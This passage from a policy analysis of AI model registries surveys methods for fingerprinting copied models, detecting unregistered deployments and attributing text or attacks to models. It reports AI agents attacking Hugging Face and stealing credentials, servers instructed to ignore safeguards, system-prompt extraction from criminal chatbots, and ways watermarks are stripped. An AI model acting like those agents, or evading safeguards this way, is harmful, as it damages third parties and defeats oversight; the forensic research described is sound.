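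Real models are less tidy than this, so an investigator needs to know how much similarity could be a coincidence. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found out by scrambling the comparison. Their test matches up the internal units of the two models in T random ways, measures the similarity each time, and computes

p = (1 + the number of random matchings at least as similar as the real one) / (T + 1).

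A small p means that two models with independent random starts would rarely look so alike. With 99 random matchings, p cannot fall below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues derived a faster version without this limit. They tested it on 21 models that share the layout of Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and for all 69, p was below 10⁻³⁰⁷, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on.

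The researchers also trained two models on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and the tests found no link between them. This result matters because many companies train on much the same parts of the internet. It also means a test of this kind will correctly treat a distilled model with its own random starting weights as unrelated to its teacher.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, need only one table from each model. A language model stores a row of n numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Their method takes the tokens that both models share, finds the rotation that best aligns one table with the other, and measures how nearly that rotation pairs each column of one table with a single column of the other. The result is a score t, which can be at most n. The probability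 of such a score in unrelated models is roughly

p ≤ n! × e^(−t²/2),

where n! (the product of all whole numbers up to n) allows for the number of possible pairings.

To test this, researchers replaced the token table of a small Qwen model (n = 896) with a new one trained for a different vocabulary. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, t was 94.5. That makes t²/2 about 4,465, which is less than the natural logarithm of 896! (about 5,199), so the bound on p exceeds 1 and the result provides no evidence of a match. After 3.3 billion tokens, t was 179.6, t²/2 was about 16,100, and p was about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. The new table had adapted to the old layers closely enough that it could be used to identify where they came from.

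Weight tests also do well in direct comparisons. The benchmark LeaFBench, described in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), has 149 versions of seven base models, produced by fine-tuning, merging, distillation and other changes. Zhang and Goldstein tested five methods on it that use weights or activations, with each method's threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs. The weakest method found 37.4% of the related pairs, and theirs found all of them. Pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller, makes some methods less reliable. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that fingerprints taken directly from the weights failed on heavily pruned copies, while its own method, which uses a model's attention patterns (how strongly it connects the words of a text), gave similarity scores of at least 0.9879.

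A match in the weights establishes that two models are related, but an investigator may also need to know whose version was copied. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu, which leaked through one of Mistral's customers, is related to Llama 2, the model Mistral had used as its starting point. If a registry had held fingerprints of Llama 2 and Mistral's model, Miqu would have matched both. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method can't yet tell which of two related models is closer to a third. An investigator could therefore show that a file belongs to the Llama 2 family, which has thousands of lawful members, but not whose version it was.

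All these tests require the suspect model's weights and at least part of the original's. They are useful when someone has published the copy or the police have seized a server, but not when the copy can only be used through a website.

### Questions planted in advance

To make copies identifiable, a developer can train a model before release to give peculiar answers to certain secret questions. Anyone who can send messages to a suspicious service can then ask it those questions. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes two earlier versions of the idea. One uses eight questions made of random characters, all with the same random answer, and counts a single correct reply as a match. The other uses 1,024 ordinary questions with slightly wrong answers, such as "Deutsch" for the official language of Germany.

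How many correct replies should count as proof depends on how often an innocent model would give them. If that probability is q for each of n questions, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least m matches is

P = Σ C(n, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n. With a random string as the answer, q is practically zero and one match is enough. "Deutsch" is a more natural mistake. If q were 1%, an innocent model would match about ten of the 1,024 answers, but the chance of 40 or more would be less than one in a hundred billion.

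The developer might also cheat, for example by asking a rival's model thousands of questions and then claiming that its oddest answers are a planted fingerprint. *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024), another survey, covers a method that makes this forgery much harder by using a cryptographic hash to decide which answer belongs to which question.

Planted answers are less durable than traces in the weights. *EverTracer* (2025) tested its own planted fingerprint on models after four kinds of pruning. The fingerprint succeeded 72% of the time after one kind and less than 30% of the time after the other three. The paper reports that its underlying score still separated marked from unmarked models, with an AUC above 0.74. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen marked model scores higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The paper describes 0.74 as strong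 and reliable, which seems generous, since at that level an unmarked model would outscore a marked one about a quarter of the time.

Developers sometimes create a fingerprint by accident. In 2024, users noticed that Llama3-V, a model by a small American team, closely resembled a Chinese model called MiniCPM. According to Zhang and Goldstein, MiniCPM's developers used rare oracle bone inscriptions as questions and the corresponding modern Chinese characters as answers. Hardly anyone else would have trained a model on this material. Two of Llama3-V's three developers apologised, and the team withdrew the model.

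Some researchers hope to go further and make a published model work properly only with its owner's permission. In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) define what such a scheme would have to achieve and prove that none can be perfectly secure against an adversary with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers from the model. The version they built relies on planted fingerprints and financial penalties. They describe it as offering "next-day security" because it detects violations after they happen.

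### Comparing ordinary answers

If nobody planted anything, an investigator can still compare the suspect's answers with those of its possible parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send both models the same short random prompts and look only at the first token of each reply. Over T prompts, their agreement is

μ = (the number of prompts on which both models give the same token) / T.

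A μ of 55% means nothing by itself, because unrelated models often choose the same next word. Nikolić and colleagues therefore measure the suspect's agreement with a group of unrelated models as well, and declare a match only if the candidate parent's agreement is significantly higher than that of every model in the group. For an unrelated model with agreement μᵢ, the standard test is

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2m(1 − m) / T),

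where m is the average of μ and μᵢ. Suppose that the candidate parent agrees with the suspect 55% of the time and an unrelated model 50%. With 100 prompts, z is about 0.7, and a gap that large would often arise by chance. With 3,000 prompts z is about 3.9, which would happen about once in 20,000 tries. The investigator must also set a stricter limit as the number of unrelated models grows, since each comparison is another opportunity for a fluke.

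Researchers tried this test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, none with more than 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, it found 80–90% of the models that descended from another, and 90–95% of its matches were correct. Using more prompts found more descendants but also produced more false matches, because the test measures resemblance. With enough prompts, it detects real resemblances that come from similar training data instead of shared weights.

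The accuracy of matching depends heavily on which unrelated models are used for comparison. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four, picked at random, fewer than 10% of the matches were right in the more varied of their two collections. Specialised coding models resemble each other, so if one is compared with general chatbots, any other coding model looks like its parent. Zhu and colleagues had a related problem when they compared models' predictions directly, because CodeLlama differed more from Llama 2, its actual parent, than two independently trained models did.

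Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, get more out of each question by choosing it carefully. They start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a public exam for language models, and keep those that the original model answers wrongly but confidently, whatever the order of the options, and that an unrelated model usually answers differently. Correct answers are poor evidence because every good model gives them. Forty questions remain, and the investigator puts each to the suspect in four different orders. The score is

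A = (the number of replies that match the original's stored answer) / 160.

Selecting the questions makes it much easier to tell a modified copy from an unrelated model. On 40 random questions, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B chose the same answer as the original 32 times, and an unrelated Qwen model did so 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the fine-tuned version matched the original 39 times and the unrelated model 10 times, which is the number expected from guessing.

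Across 770 pairs from 56 public models with between 1.7 billion and 14 billion weights, this method detected 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Changes to the related models included fine-tuning, merging, compression and distillation. On the same pairs, Nikolić and colleagues' test detected only 19.4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older test because many pairs matched a raw text-predicting model with one designed for chat-formatted input. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model raw text, the older test was slightly better overall, with an AUC of 0.988 against 0.965, although the new one still detected more copies at the 1% false-alarm rate. They also varied how the suspect model was run, for instance by giving it hidden instructions or a role to play, and detected 93.5% of the related pairs.

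Whoever prepares the questions needs access to the original model's probabilities for each answer. The suspect model only has to reply in text, as any public chatbot does. Checking one suspect model takes about 38 seconds.

### False alarms in a large search

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, most of a test's alarms can be wrong when it is used to search a large collection. Suppose a site hosts a million models, and 100 of them are true copies of a registered model. A test that finds 90% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 copies and 9,999 other models, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms would be right. If the false-alarm rate were 0.01%, the test would flag the same 90 copies and about 100 other models. Nearly half the alarms would then be right, and an office could investigate all 190 cases, which it could hardly do with 10,000.

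In general, if a fraction r of the models are copies, and the test finds a share d of them and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

share of alarms that are right = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f).

For this reason, the 90–95% that Nikolić and colleagues achieved would not hold in a search like the imaginary one, where only one model in 10,000 is a copy. In the larger of their two collections, 383 of the 531 models were descendants of others.

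False alarms become more common as the registry grows. If it held 100 models and an investigator compared every suspect model with each of them, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per comparison would become about 1% per suspect, and the office would again have some 10,000 wrongly flagged models to investigate.

Nobody has shown that a test based on a model's answers can reach a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Zhang and colleagues tested 672 pairs of unrelated models, so their 1% rate corresponds to about seven false alarms. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a researcher would need about 30,000 independent comparisons with no false alarms.

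Weight tests largely avoid this problem. An investigator can require a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰ or lower, which leaves practically no accidental matches even among a million models and thousands of registry entries. Zhang and Goldstein's method compares one pair of tables at a time and runs on modest hardware, so a site like Hugging Face, which has the weights of every model it hosts, could realistically apply it to every upload. The matches would still include a huge number of lawful descendants of open-weight models, so the test would be most useful for closed models, which should have no public descendants.

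Answer tests work better for confirming a suspicion than for searching. A match on the test with 90% detection and 1% false alarms multiplies the odds that a model is a copy by 90. If a tip-off had already put the probability at 50%, a match would raise it to about 99%. But Zhang and colleagues warn against using their scores as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement, and recommend weighing them alongside licences, development records and other technical evidence.

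### The dispute over Pangu

Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights, on June 30, 2025. Four days later a group called HonestAGI accused the company of building it from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba, while claiming to have started from scratch. HonestAGI said Huawei had expanded Qwen and continued training it, a technique known as upcycling.

The group's paper, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, uses a very simple fingerprint. For each layer of a model, it computes σ, the standard deviation of the weights in one of the attention matrices, which measures how widely they spread. This gives a curve with one point per layer. The test is then the correlation between two models' curves,

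ρ = corr((σ₁, σ₂, …) of model A, (σ₁, σ₂, …) of model B).

Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927 across four kinds of matrix. Most pairs among the twelve models the group compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Several models with a known parent also had nearly the same curves as that parent, including one that Alibaba made by upcycling.

A second piece of evidence came from TMTPost, where zhangxinyue (2025) reported that Huawei's published code still contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

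Huawei denied the accusation the next day. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reports that the company said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had important innovations in its architecture. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the developers acknowledged referring to other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards. The Decoder noted that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained.

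The copyright line is weak evidence because developers routinely reuse the code that runs a model, and can do so without its weights. When Zhang and Goldstein tried the correlation method on LeaFBench, it found 99.2% of related pairs with 1% false alarms, which is surprisingly good for such a crude test. But LeaFBench contains no upcycled models, so this is little evidence that the method detects the kind of copying HonestAGI alleged. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so each curve has only 48 points, and neighbouring points tend to be similar. Two such curves can resemble each other by chance far more easily than two sets of billions of weights. Some pairs within the Qwen family correlated at only 0.4 and others at 0.9, so the measure doesn't follow ancestry very closely.

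HonestAGI also went well beyond its evidence. It claimed in its paper that Pangu's main contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct", which no comparison of weights could show. The paper also gives the length of Pangu's training as both 13 trillion and 15 trillion tokens. The evidence makes it plausible that Pangu descends from Qwen, but a regulator should not have punished anyone on the basis of it.

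Both companies had published their weights, so others could run stronger tests. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu among 25 models they compared in the 2026 version of their paper. They describe its origin as unclear, give no verdict, and say their method is not designed to make direct accusations. They were more definite about Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, finding no significant link between the two models' weights. These models have very similar architectures, with 61 layers each, so a registry entry that described only the architecture could easily have made one look like a copy of the other.

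The American agencies' claim that Moonshot distilled Claude to train Kimi K3 is harder to check. Tests that compare weights cannot confirm it, and similar answers from Claude and Kimi K3 would be ambiguous evidence. Zhang and Goldstein cite research showing that models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions.

### What a registry would have to store

Fingerprints are much smaller than models. The next table gives approximate sizes, using Kimi K2 as the example for the two largest items.

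| Item | Size | What it could match | Harm if it leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of each file | 32 bytes per file | Exact copies | Practically none |
| Spread of the weights in each layer | Under 1 kilobyte for 48 layers | Altered copies, if investigators have the files | Very little |
| 40 selected questions with the original's answers | Tens of kilobytes | Altered copies that answer questions | Questions lose much of their value |
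| 1,024 planted questions and answers | About 100 kilobytes | Altered copies that answer questions | Questions lose much of their value |
| Table of token weights | 2.3 gigabytes | Altered copies, if investigators have the files | A small part of the model becomes public |
| All the weights | 594 gigabytes | Anything that current or future tests can detect | Theft of the whole model |

Hashes should be easy to add to any registry. Secret questions need more care, because they work best while the operator of a suspicious service doesn't know them. An office that stored them for every leading model would have to protect them and limit who could use them. It would also gradually use them up, since asking a question reveals it to the operator.

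Planted questions are hard to replace after a leak. A developer can put new ones into its next release, but copies already in circulation contain only the old ones. The kind of questions that Zhang and colleagues select are easier to replace because they rely on the model's natural mistakes. Producing a new set requires the original model and took about four and a half minutes on the models they tested. They suggest drawing the questions from private collections.

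Storing the weights would solve that problem and let officials apply better tests as researchers invent them. But it would also create the tempting target for thieves that the 2023 proposal avoided. Having developers keep their own weights and run tests under official supervision would be safer. Officials could then also use the registry's hash to check that the developer was testing the registered file and not a substitute. The developer would have to keep old versions for some years, and the law would have to say who takes over if the developer goes bankrupt.

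This arrangement could even help with models stolen before registration. An unfinished version, like those taken from Fireworks' customers, usually comes from the same training run as the finished model, so a weight test should link the two once the developer registers the finished one. The fingerprint would also cover a family of fine-tuned versions, which fits the 2024 design's proposal to register families instead of individual models.

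A registry could also ask developers to name the models they started from. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, a page describing the model, but developers rarely disclosed in a standard form which other models had influenced theirs, for instance through distillation or synthetic training data. Chae and colleagues propose a new card that puts a model's heritage ahead of its abilities. If registry entries included this heritage, an investigator who had matched a model to a large family could set aside the relatives whose developers had declared their parentage and concentrate on the rest.

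## Can anyone notice an unregistered model that runs in private?

Before investigators can test whether a model is a copy, somebody has to notice that it exists. A registry can't help, because it contains only what people have reported. Whether anyone notices depends mostly on where the model runs. The table below lists settings from most to least visible.

| Setting | Who could notice the model | What they could see | What might raise suspicion |
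|---|---|---|---|
| A public service | Anyone who uses it | Answers, advertising and prices | No registry entry, or answers that resemble another company's model |
| A file on a hosting site | The site and its visitors | The weights, the description and the uploader's account | A match with a closed model, or a description that advertises missing safeguards |
| A private server that the internet can reach | Companies that scan the internet | The server's address and often a list of its models | An unfamiliar or unusually large model |
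| Rented cloud computers | The cloud company | The account, the number of chips and the amount of data moved | False customer details, or a complaint from a victim |
| The operator's own disconnected hardware | Suppliers, colleagues and neighbours | Deliveries, equipment and electricity use | Usually nothing, unless somebody talks |

China, the European Union and New York all let a private person run a downloaded model without registering it, so most of the models that a search found would be legal.

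### Public services

A service that wants customers has to advertise, so it is the easiest kind of deployment to check against a registry. China's internet regulator requires generative AI services to display the name and filing number of the model they use, so users can spot a service that has none. Criminals also advertise AI services, but they do not file the models they use.

WormGPT, a chatbot for writing scam emails and malicious software, went on sale on a hacking forum in June 2023. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) reports that the chatbot's maker built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion weights that the research group EleutherAI had released two years earlier. GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train, so it would have been exempt even under the lower threshold that the 2024 registry design set for dangerous fields. The service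 closed in August 2023, on the day the journalist Brian Krebs revealed who had made it.

Other sellers then took over the name. Simonovich, who works for the security company Cato Networks, accessed two chatbots that sellers had advertised as WormGPT in October 2024 and February 2025, and got each to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions an operator places before every conversation. The newer chatbot answered that it ran on Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The older one's instructions mentioned Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the chatbot also gave some details of Mixtral's internal layout. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* reports that neither developer replied to a request for comment.

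A model's description of itself is weak evidence of what it is. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) required 15 models to identify themselves during simulated cyberattacks. At some point, 13 of them identified themselves as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old Anthropic model that was not used in any of the attacks. Details of Mixtral's layout are also public, so another model could have learned them from the internet. The instructions are better evidence, since the seller had little reason to mention Mixtral in them unless the chatbot used it.

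If Simonovich was right about both, xAI could look for the account sending the requests and close it, but Mistral could do nothing about a copy of Mixtral that somebody else already had.

Sellers also lie about which models they run. The developer of Xanthorox, another criminal service, advertised a custom model that ran on dedicated servers and used nothing from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* noted that nobody could verify the developer's promises of privacy. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that Xanthorox relied on several commercial AI products, including Google's Gemini. Google disabled the accounts it had identified.

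Google's researchers believe that criminals struggle to develop their own models and mostly use well-known ones instead. That is plausible, but cases like Xanthorox are also the easiest for a developer to solve, because it has records of the requests. If Xanthorox had run on its own model, as advertised, Google would have had no account to find.

A broader search suggests that many services use models without safeguards. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched seven public directories of AI tools and identified the models behind 188 web applications. Of these, 52 used "uncensored" models, which lack working safeguards against harmful requests. Some offered erotic role-play and others helped with hacking. The researchers also found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums. They could only count applications whose models they identified,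 so they probably missed those whose operators did not disclose the model.

### Files on hosting sites

Hugging Face could run weight tests on every upload, but Lin and colleagues say the site acts against uncensored models only when a user reports one. Trying out every model would be impractical because the site had about 700,000 language models in June 2024 and installing one takes at least ten minutes. A single computer would need more than 13 years to install them all.

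Lin and colleagues instead judged models by their links to other models and datasets. They drew a graph of 17,104 models, linking each to the models and datasets that had gone into it, and marked 1,218 that they already knew to be uncensored. They then trained a program to predict from these links which other models were uncensored. For example, if someone had fine-tuned an uncensored model on a collection of harmful answers, the result was probably uncensored too.

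The program flagged 11,598 models. The researchers tested 84 of them, chosen at random, and all were uncensored, so probably fewer than 4% of the flagged models were false alarms. The test didn't measure how many uncensored models the program missed. The program relied on what uploaders had written about their models' origins, which a thief would have good reason to leave blank or falsify.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. The figure is lower probably mainly because 10a Labs counted only models whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed, while Lin and colleagues counted any model without safeguards. Their list therefore includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary model that Mistral itself published and users have downloaded more than 19 million times.

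10a Labs searched for telltale words in English, Chinese and Japanese, looked through the uploads of 15 prolific producers, and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. No person checked GPT-5's decisions, and the company didn't measure their accuracy. The search also left out all private storage and ModelScope, a large Chinese hosting site. Like any keyword search, it works best at finding people who openly describe what they did.

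Most of them do advertise, because they want others to use their models. 10a Labs found another 8,164 uploads that were compressed versions of uncensored models, 52% of them from just three accounts. One of these accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models remain elsewhere. People published about 89 original uncensored models a month before an automatic tool for removing safeguards came out in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the months that followed.

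A model's files don't show how people use it. To find that out, 10a Labs looked at GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. The rest could have had either lawful or harmful uses. An official looking for misuse would therefore learn more from these applications' code than from another list of models, though many people who write such code never publish it.

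### Private servers that scanners can reach

Many people run models with Ollama, a free program for private computers. By default, it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. Users can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting, and many do so without adding a password.

Censys, a company that continually scans the internet for devices, describes in *Ollama Drama* how it looks for Ollama servers. It sends requests to internet addresses and records which ones respond as Ollama would. An open server will also list its models for anyone who asks. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by Censys and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, covers 293 days of these scans. The researchers found 175,108 servers in 130 countries.

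Most of the servers weren't permanent public services. More than a third were observed only once, while 13% accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Home internet connections often change address, so if the researchers identified servers by address, they may have counted some machines several times. The count of about 23,000 persistent servers is probably a better guide than the total to how many people were running an open model at any one time.

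The models were mostly small. The largest group of servers, 26%, ran models with 8 to 14 billion weights, and the most common families were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2. A copy of a frontier model would stand out among these if its operator had left the name and size unchanged. Ollama also reports a hash for each model package, so a scanner could recognise a package it had seen before. But someone who packaged stolen weights independently would produce a new hash.

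SentinelLABS found 201 servers with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. It calls this count a minimum because it could only read instructions that the servers revealed. The number of servers running models without safeguards could be far higher, since an uncensored model doesn't need such instructions.

Finding a server is much easier than finding its owner. SentinelLABS sorted the servers' addresses by type of network and found that 32% belonged to the largest cloud companies and another 32% to telephone companies and home internet providers. It couldn't classify 16% to 19%, depending on the method. An official can ask a cloud company to contact its customer, but normally needs a court order or some other legal power over the internet provider to identify the person using a home internet connection.

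The study covers only Ollama servers whose owners had opened them to strangers. It can't be used to estimate how many private models exist, because the scan misses anyone who keeps Ollama's default setting or runs a model with other software. A person hiding a stolen model would have more reason than most to keep the server closed.

### Rented computers

A cloud company has more information about a customer than an internet scan can provide. It has the customer's name and payment method, which are useful if it has checked them, and it can see how many chips the customer rents and how much data moves in and out. It usually can't see what the chips are computing, or has promised not to look. Recent Nvidia chips can also encrypt data while they work on it, so that even the cloud company can't read it.

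These records are better for spotting a large training run than a copied model. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks, but someone with a copy of Kimi K2 could run it on eight. Renting all eight at $20 an hour would cost about $14,600 a month. A hospital running a lawful model of the same size would rent the same equipment, and both would have to move a file of several hundred gigabytes onto it.

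A stolen credit card or a complaint from a victim would attract more attention. As SentinelLABS points out, a cloud company can switch off a harmful server it has identified or block its connections, whereas security teams often have no authority over a computer in somebody's home. That makes rented computers a fairly good place to stop misuse if someone outside has already noticed it.

### What the writing reveals

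People who run a model in private often want to use its answers elsewhere, such as in scam messages or published articles. Others can then study that text without access to the computer that produced it.

Models differ enough in their writing that a program can often tell them apart. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, collected 240,000 conversations with six models and trained a program to identify each model by its word choice, punctuation and reply length. After a few turns of a new conversation, the program identified the right model 98% of the time. It distinguished gpt-oss-120b from the smaller gpt-oss-20b with 95% accuracy.

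The test had only six possible answers, and the researchers had plenty of examples of each. Investigators would have no examples from an unreleased model unless its developer supplied some, which a registry could ask for. Even then, recognising the model wouldn't reveal who was running it. If a scam message reads like gpt-oss-120b, the sender could be any of the many people who downloaded that model legally.

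With a closed model, the sender might be a paying customer. The developer could search its records for the message. Finding nothing would be a valuable clue that somebody is running a copy elsewhere, but not proof, because the sender could have edited the text or the developer may no longer have the conversation.

White and colleagues couldn't check how often they named the right model in real scams, because scammers don't say which one they use, so they tested whether they could tell if two conversations came from the same source. For suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp, comparing a single pair of conversations gave an AUC of 0.81 after they removed repeated messages. In laboratory tests with 50 conversations from each source, the AUC was 0.94. Police might find linking conversations more useful than knowing the model's name, since it could connect hundreds of victims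 to one criminal group.

A watermark is a more deliberate way to mark text. In a well-known version from 2023, a secret key and the previous token together determine which part of the vocabulary is "green" at each step, and the program that runs the model slightly favours green tokens. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count them. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, and G of a text's T tokens are green, then

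z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. A 200-token text written without the watermark should contain about 100 green tokens. If a text of that length contains 140, z is about 5.7, and an unwatermarked text would score that high by chance less than once in a hundred million texts.

Watermarking works well for text from a developer's own service, but the program that chooses each token normally adds the watermark, so someone who has the weights can run them with a program that doesn't. Developers can train a watermark into the weights instead, though fine-tuning may weaken it. White and colleagues also say that rewriting the text with another model defeats watermarks that have no special defence against it. The AUC of their own test for linking conversations fell by 0.10 when another model had rephrased every reply, but recovered when they had ten pairs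 of conversations.

A registry that held the developers' watermark keys could help officials trace text from registered services. It would do little to expose private copies, because most text has no watermark, so a missing one doesn't prove that the text came from an unregistered model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

July's break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it can be for a victim to identify a model from its actions. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events, but when it disclosed the attack on July 16, it didn't know which model was responsible, or even whether the attacker had used an open-weight model or bypassed the safeguards of a hosted one.

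The answer came from OpenAI, the model's developer. Willison (2026) reconstructed the sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, using a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach on the day of the disclosure, apparently without suspecting its own models. On July 19 it began to investigate an intrusion into its own systems and to cancel the stolen credentials. Some belonged to Hugging Face, so on July 20 OpenAI asked it to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

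The next day OpenAI (2026) publicly attributed the attack to several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. A week later it added that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never planned to offer to the public.

A registry entry would have helped very little, because Hugging Face couldn't have compared a model's size or training data with a log of an attacker's actions. Hugging Face also didn't need a registry to find a contact at OpenAI, since the two companies were talking on the first day. The 2024 design wouldn't have required an entry for a prototype that was never going to be released. If both companies had sent lists of the stolen credentials to a single government office, it might have made the connection sooner, but that would have been a benefit of incident reporting rather than registration. OpenAI made the connection anyway, four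 days after the disclosure.

This was also an unusually favourable case. OpenAI ran the models on its own computers, had records of what they did and was willing to admit responsibility. Someone running a stolen copy would not have asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials.

### Recognising a model by its actions

Defenders can learn more by preparing for an attack. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that appeared to hold valuable passwords. To get them, an attacking AI agent had to state which model it was using and write plausible text, such as an explanation of a planned change to the system.

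For each attack, the researchers turned the text into a profile, f, based on how often short sequences of characters occurred. They compared it with a stored profile, Tₘ, for each known model m, using

score(m) = cos(f − μ, Tₘ − μ),

where cos is cosine similarity, the measure used to compare weights, and μ is the average of the profiles on file. Subtracting μ removes what all the models have in common. The model with the highest score is the best guess.

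The researchers used this comparison when an agent hadn't given a believable name. Together, the two methods identified the right model among 15 candidates about 90% of the time. When they told six of the models to give a false name, the names became useless, but the writing still helped to identify the models.

These results depend on having the right model on file, because otherwise the method returns whichever known model is closest. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models that browsed websites. When the true model was among the known ones, the program identified some models almost perfectly from their clicks, scrolling and timing. When it had to recognise that a model was new, the AUC was above 0.6 for most models, which is only a little better than guessing. For one model, it did worse than guessing on three of the four sets of tasks.

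Accuracy also depends on the agent's harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its decisions. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their program on one harness and tested it on another, its accuracy fell almost to chance. Training it on both restored much of the lost accuracy. But an attacker can write a new harness, and investigators would have no data from it to train on.

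A registry could help by collecting samples of each model's writing and behaviour. This would take little work, since Pasquini and colleagues can add a new model to their system with a few recorded attacks. The samples would be most useful for identifying a stolen closed model, provided the thief hadn't fine-tuned it enough to change how it writes and behaves.

Attackers' mistakes may remain a better source of evidence than any of these methods. Pasquini and colleagues mention a real campaign in which Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified a DeepSeek model. The investigators learned this from session logs and configuration files that the attacker had accidentally left where others could read them, so they didn't have to infer it from the attack.

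### Private hardware and indirect traces

None of this works if the model runs on its operator's own disconnected computer and the results never leave the building. A company could use a stolen model to plan its research, or a government laboratory to design weapons, without showing any of its answers to outsiders. Investigators would then have to look for traces of the people and equipment instead.

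Someone might notice the hardware purchase. A server with eight H100s is expensive enough that the seller will probably have a record of who bought it. But the record would not show whether the buyer planned to run a stolen model, a lawful one or a weather forecast. The two desktop computers that ran Kimi K2 Thinking would be even less conspicuous, since anyone can buy them in an ordinary shop.

Electricity use isn't a much better way to detect a private model. The eight-chip server can draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly the average use of eight American homes. That might look strange on a household bill, though some electric car chargers draw as much while running. In an office or factory, hardly anyone would notice. The two desktop computers together use less power than a hair dryer.

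People are more likely to give an operation away, especially a large one. If each of n people who know about it has an independent chance p of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p were 2%, a figure chosen for illustration, a group of three would face a 6% chance of exposure each year, and a company where 50 people know the secret would face a 64% chance. A large training project is therefore hard to keep secret, but running a copy takes far fewer people, so it is easier to hide. In an intelligence agency, p would also be much lower, because employees could go to prison for talking.

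The case of former Google engineer Linwei Ding shows how such a discovery can happen. In early December 2023, a Google investigator questioned Ding about some uploads the company had detected. Google learned only later that month that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese AI company. It then searched Ding's network history and found an earlier, larger set of uploads. The FBI later searched Ding's home and seized electronic devices. If Ding had not sought investors, Google might have taken much longer to find the earlier uploads.

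Police may also find a model by accident when they seize computers in a fraud or hacking case. A registry could then be useful if it held hashes or fingerprints to compare with the files. But the police would first have to realise that a very large file was a model worth checking. If the drive is encrypted and the owner won't give up the password, police may be unable to tell what is on it.

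## What can regulators and courts do with a registry once a copy is found?

Suppose police seize a server, and a test of the weights shows that the model on it descends from a registered one. They can use the registry to find out which company to call, and the entry may help a court decide whose model it was. But the registry doesn't record who copied the file or who else has it. Officials' options then depend mostly on whether they can identify the person who ran the model and bring that person before a court.

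### What an entry adds to a case

A lawsuit can't get far until someone delivers the papers to the defendant. McKernon and colleagues point out that this is one reason companies must register an agent to accept them, and an AI registry would give officials a similar contact at each developer. That contact helps when the developer is accused of breaking a rule, but if the model was stolen, the registry entry identifies only the developer it was stolen from.

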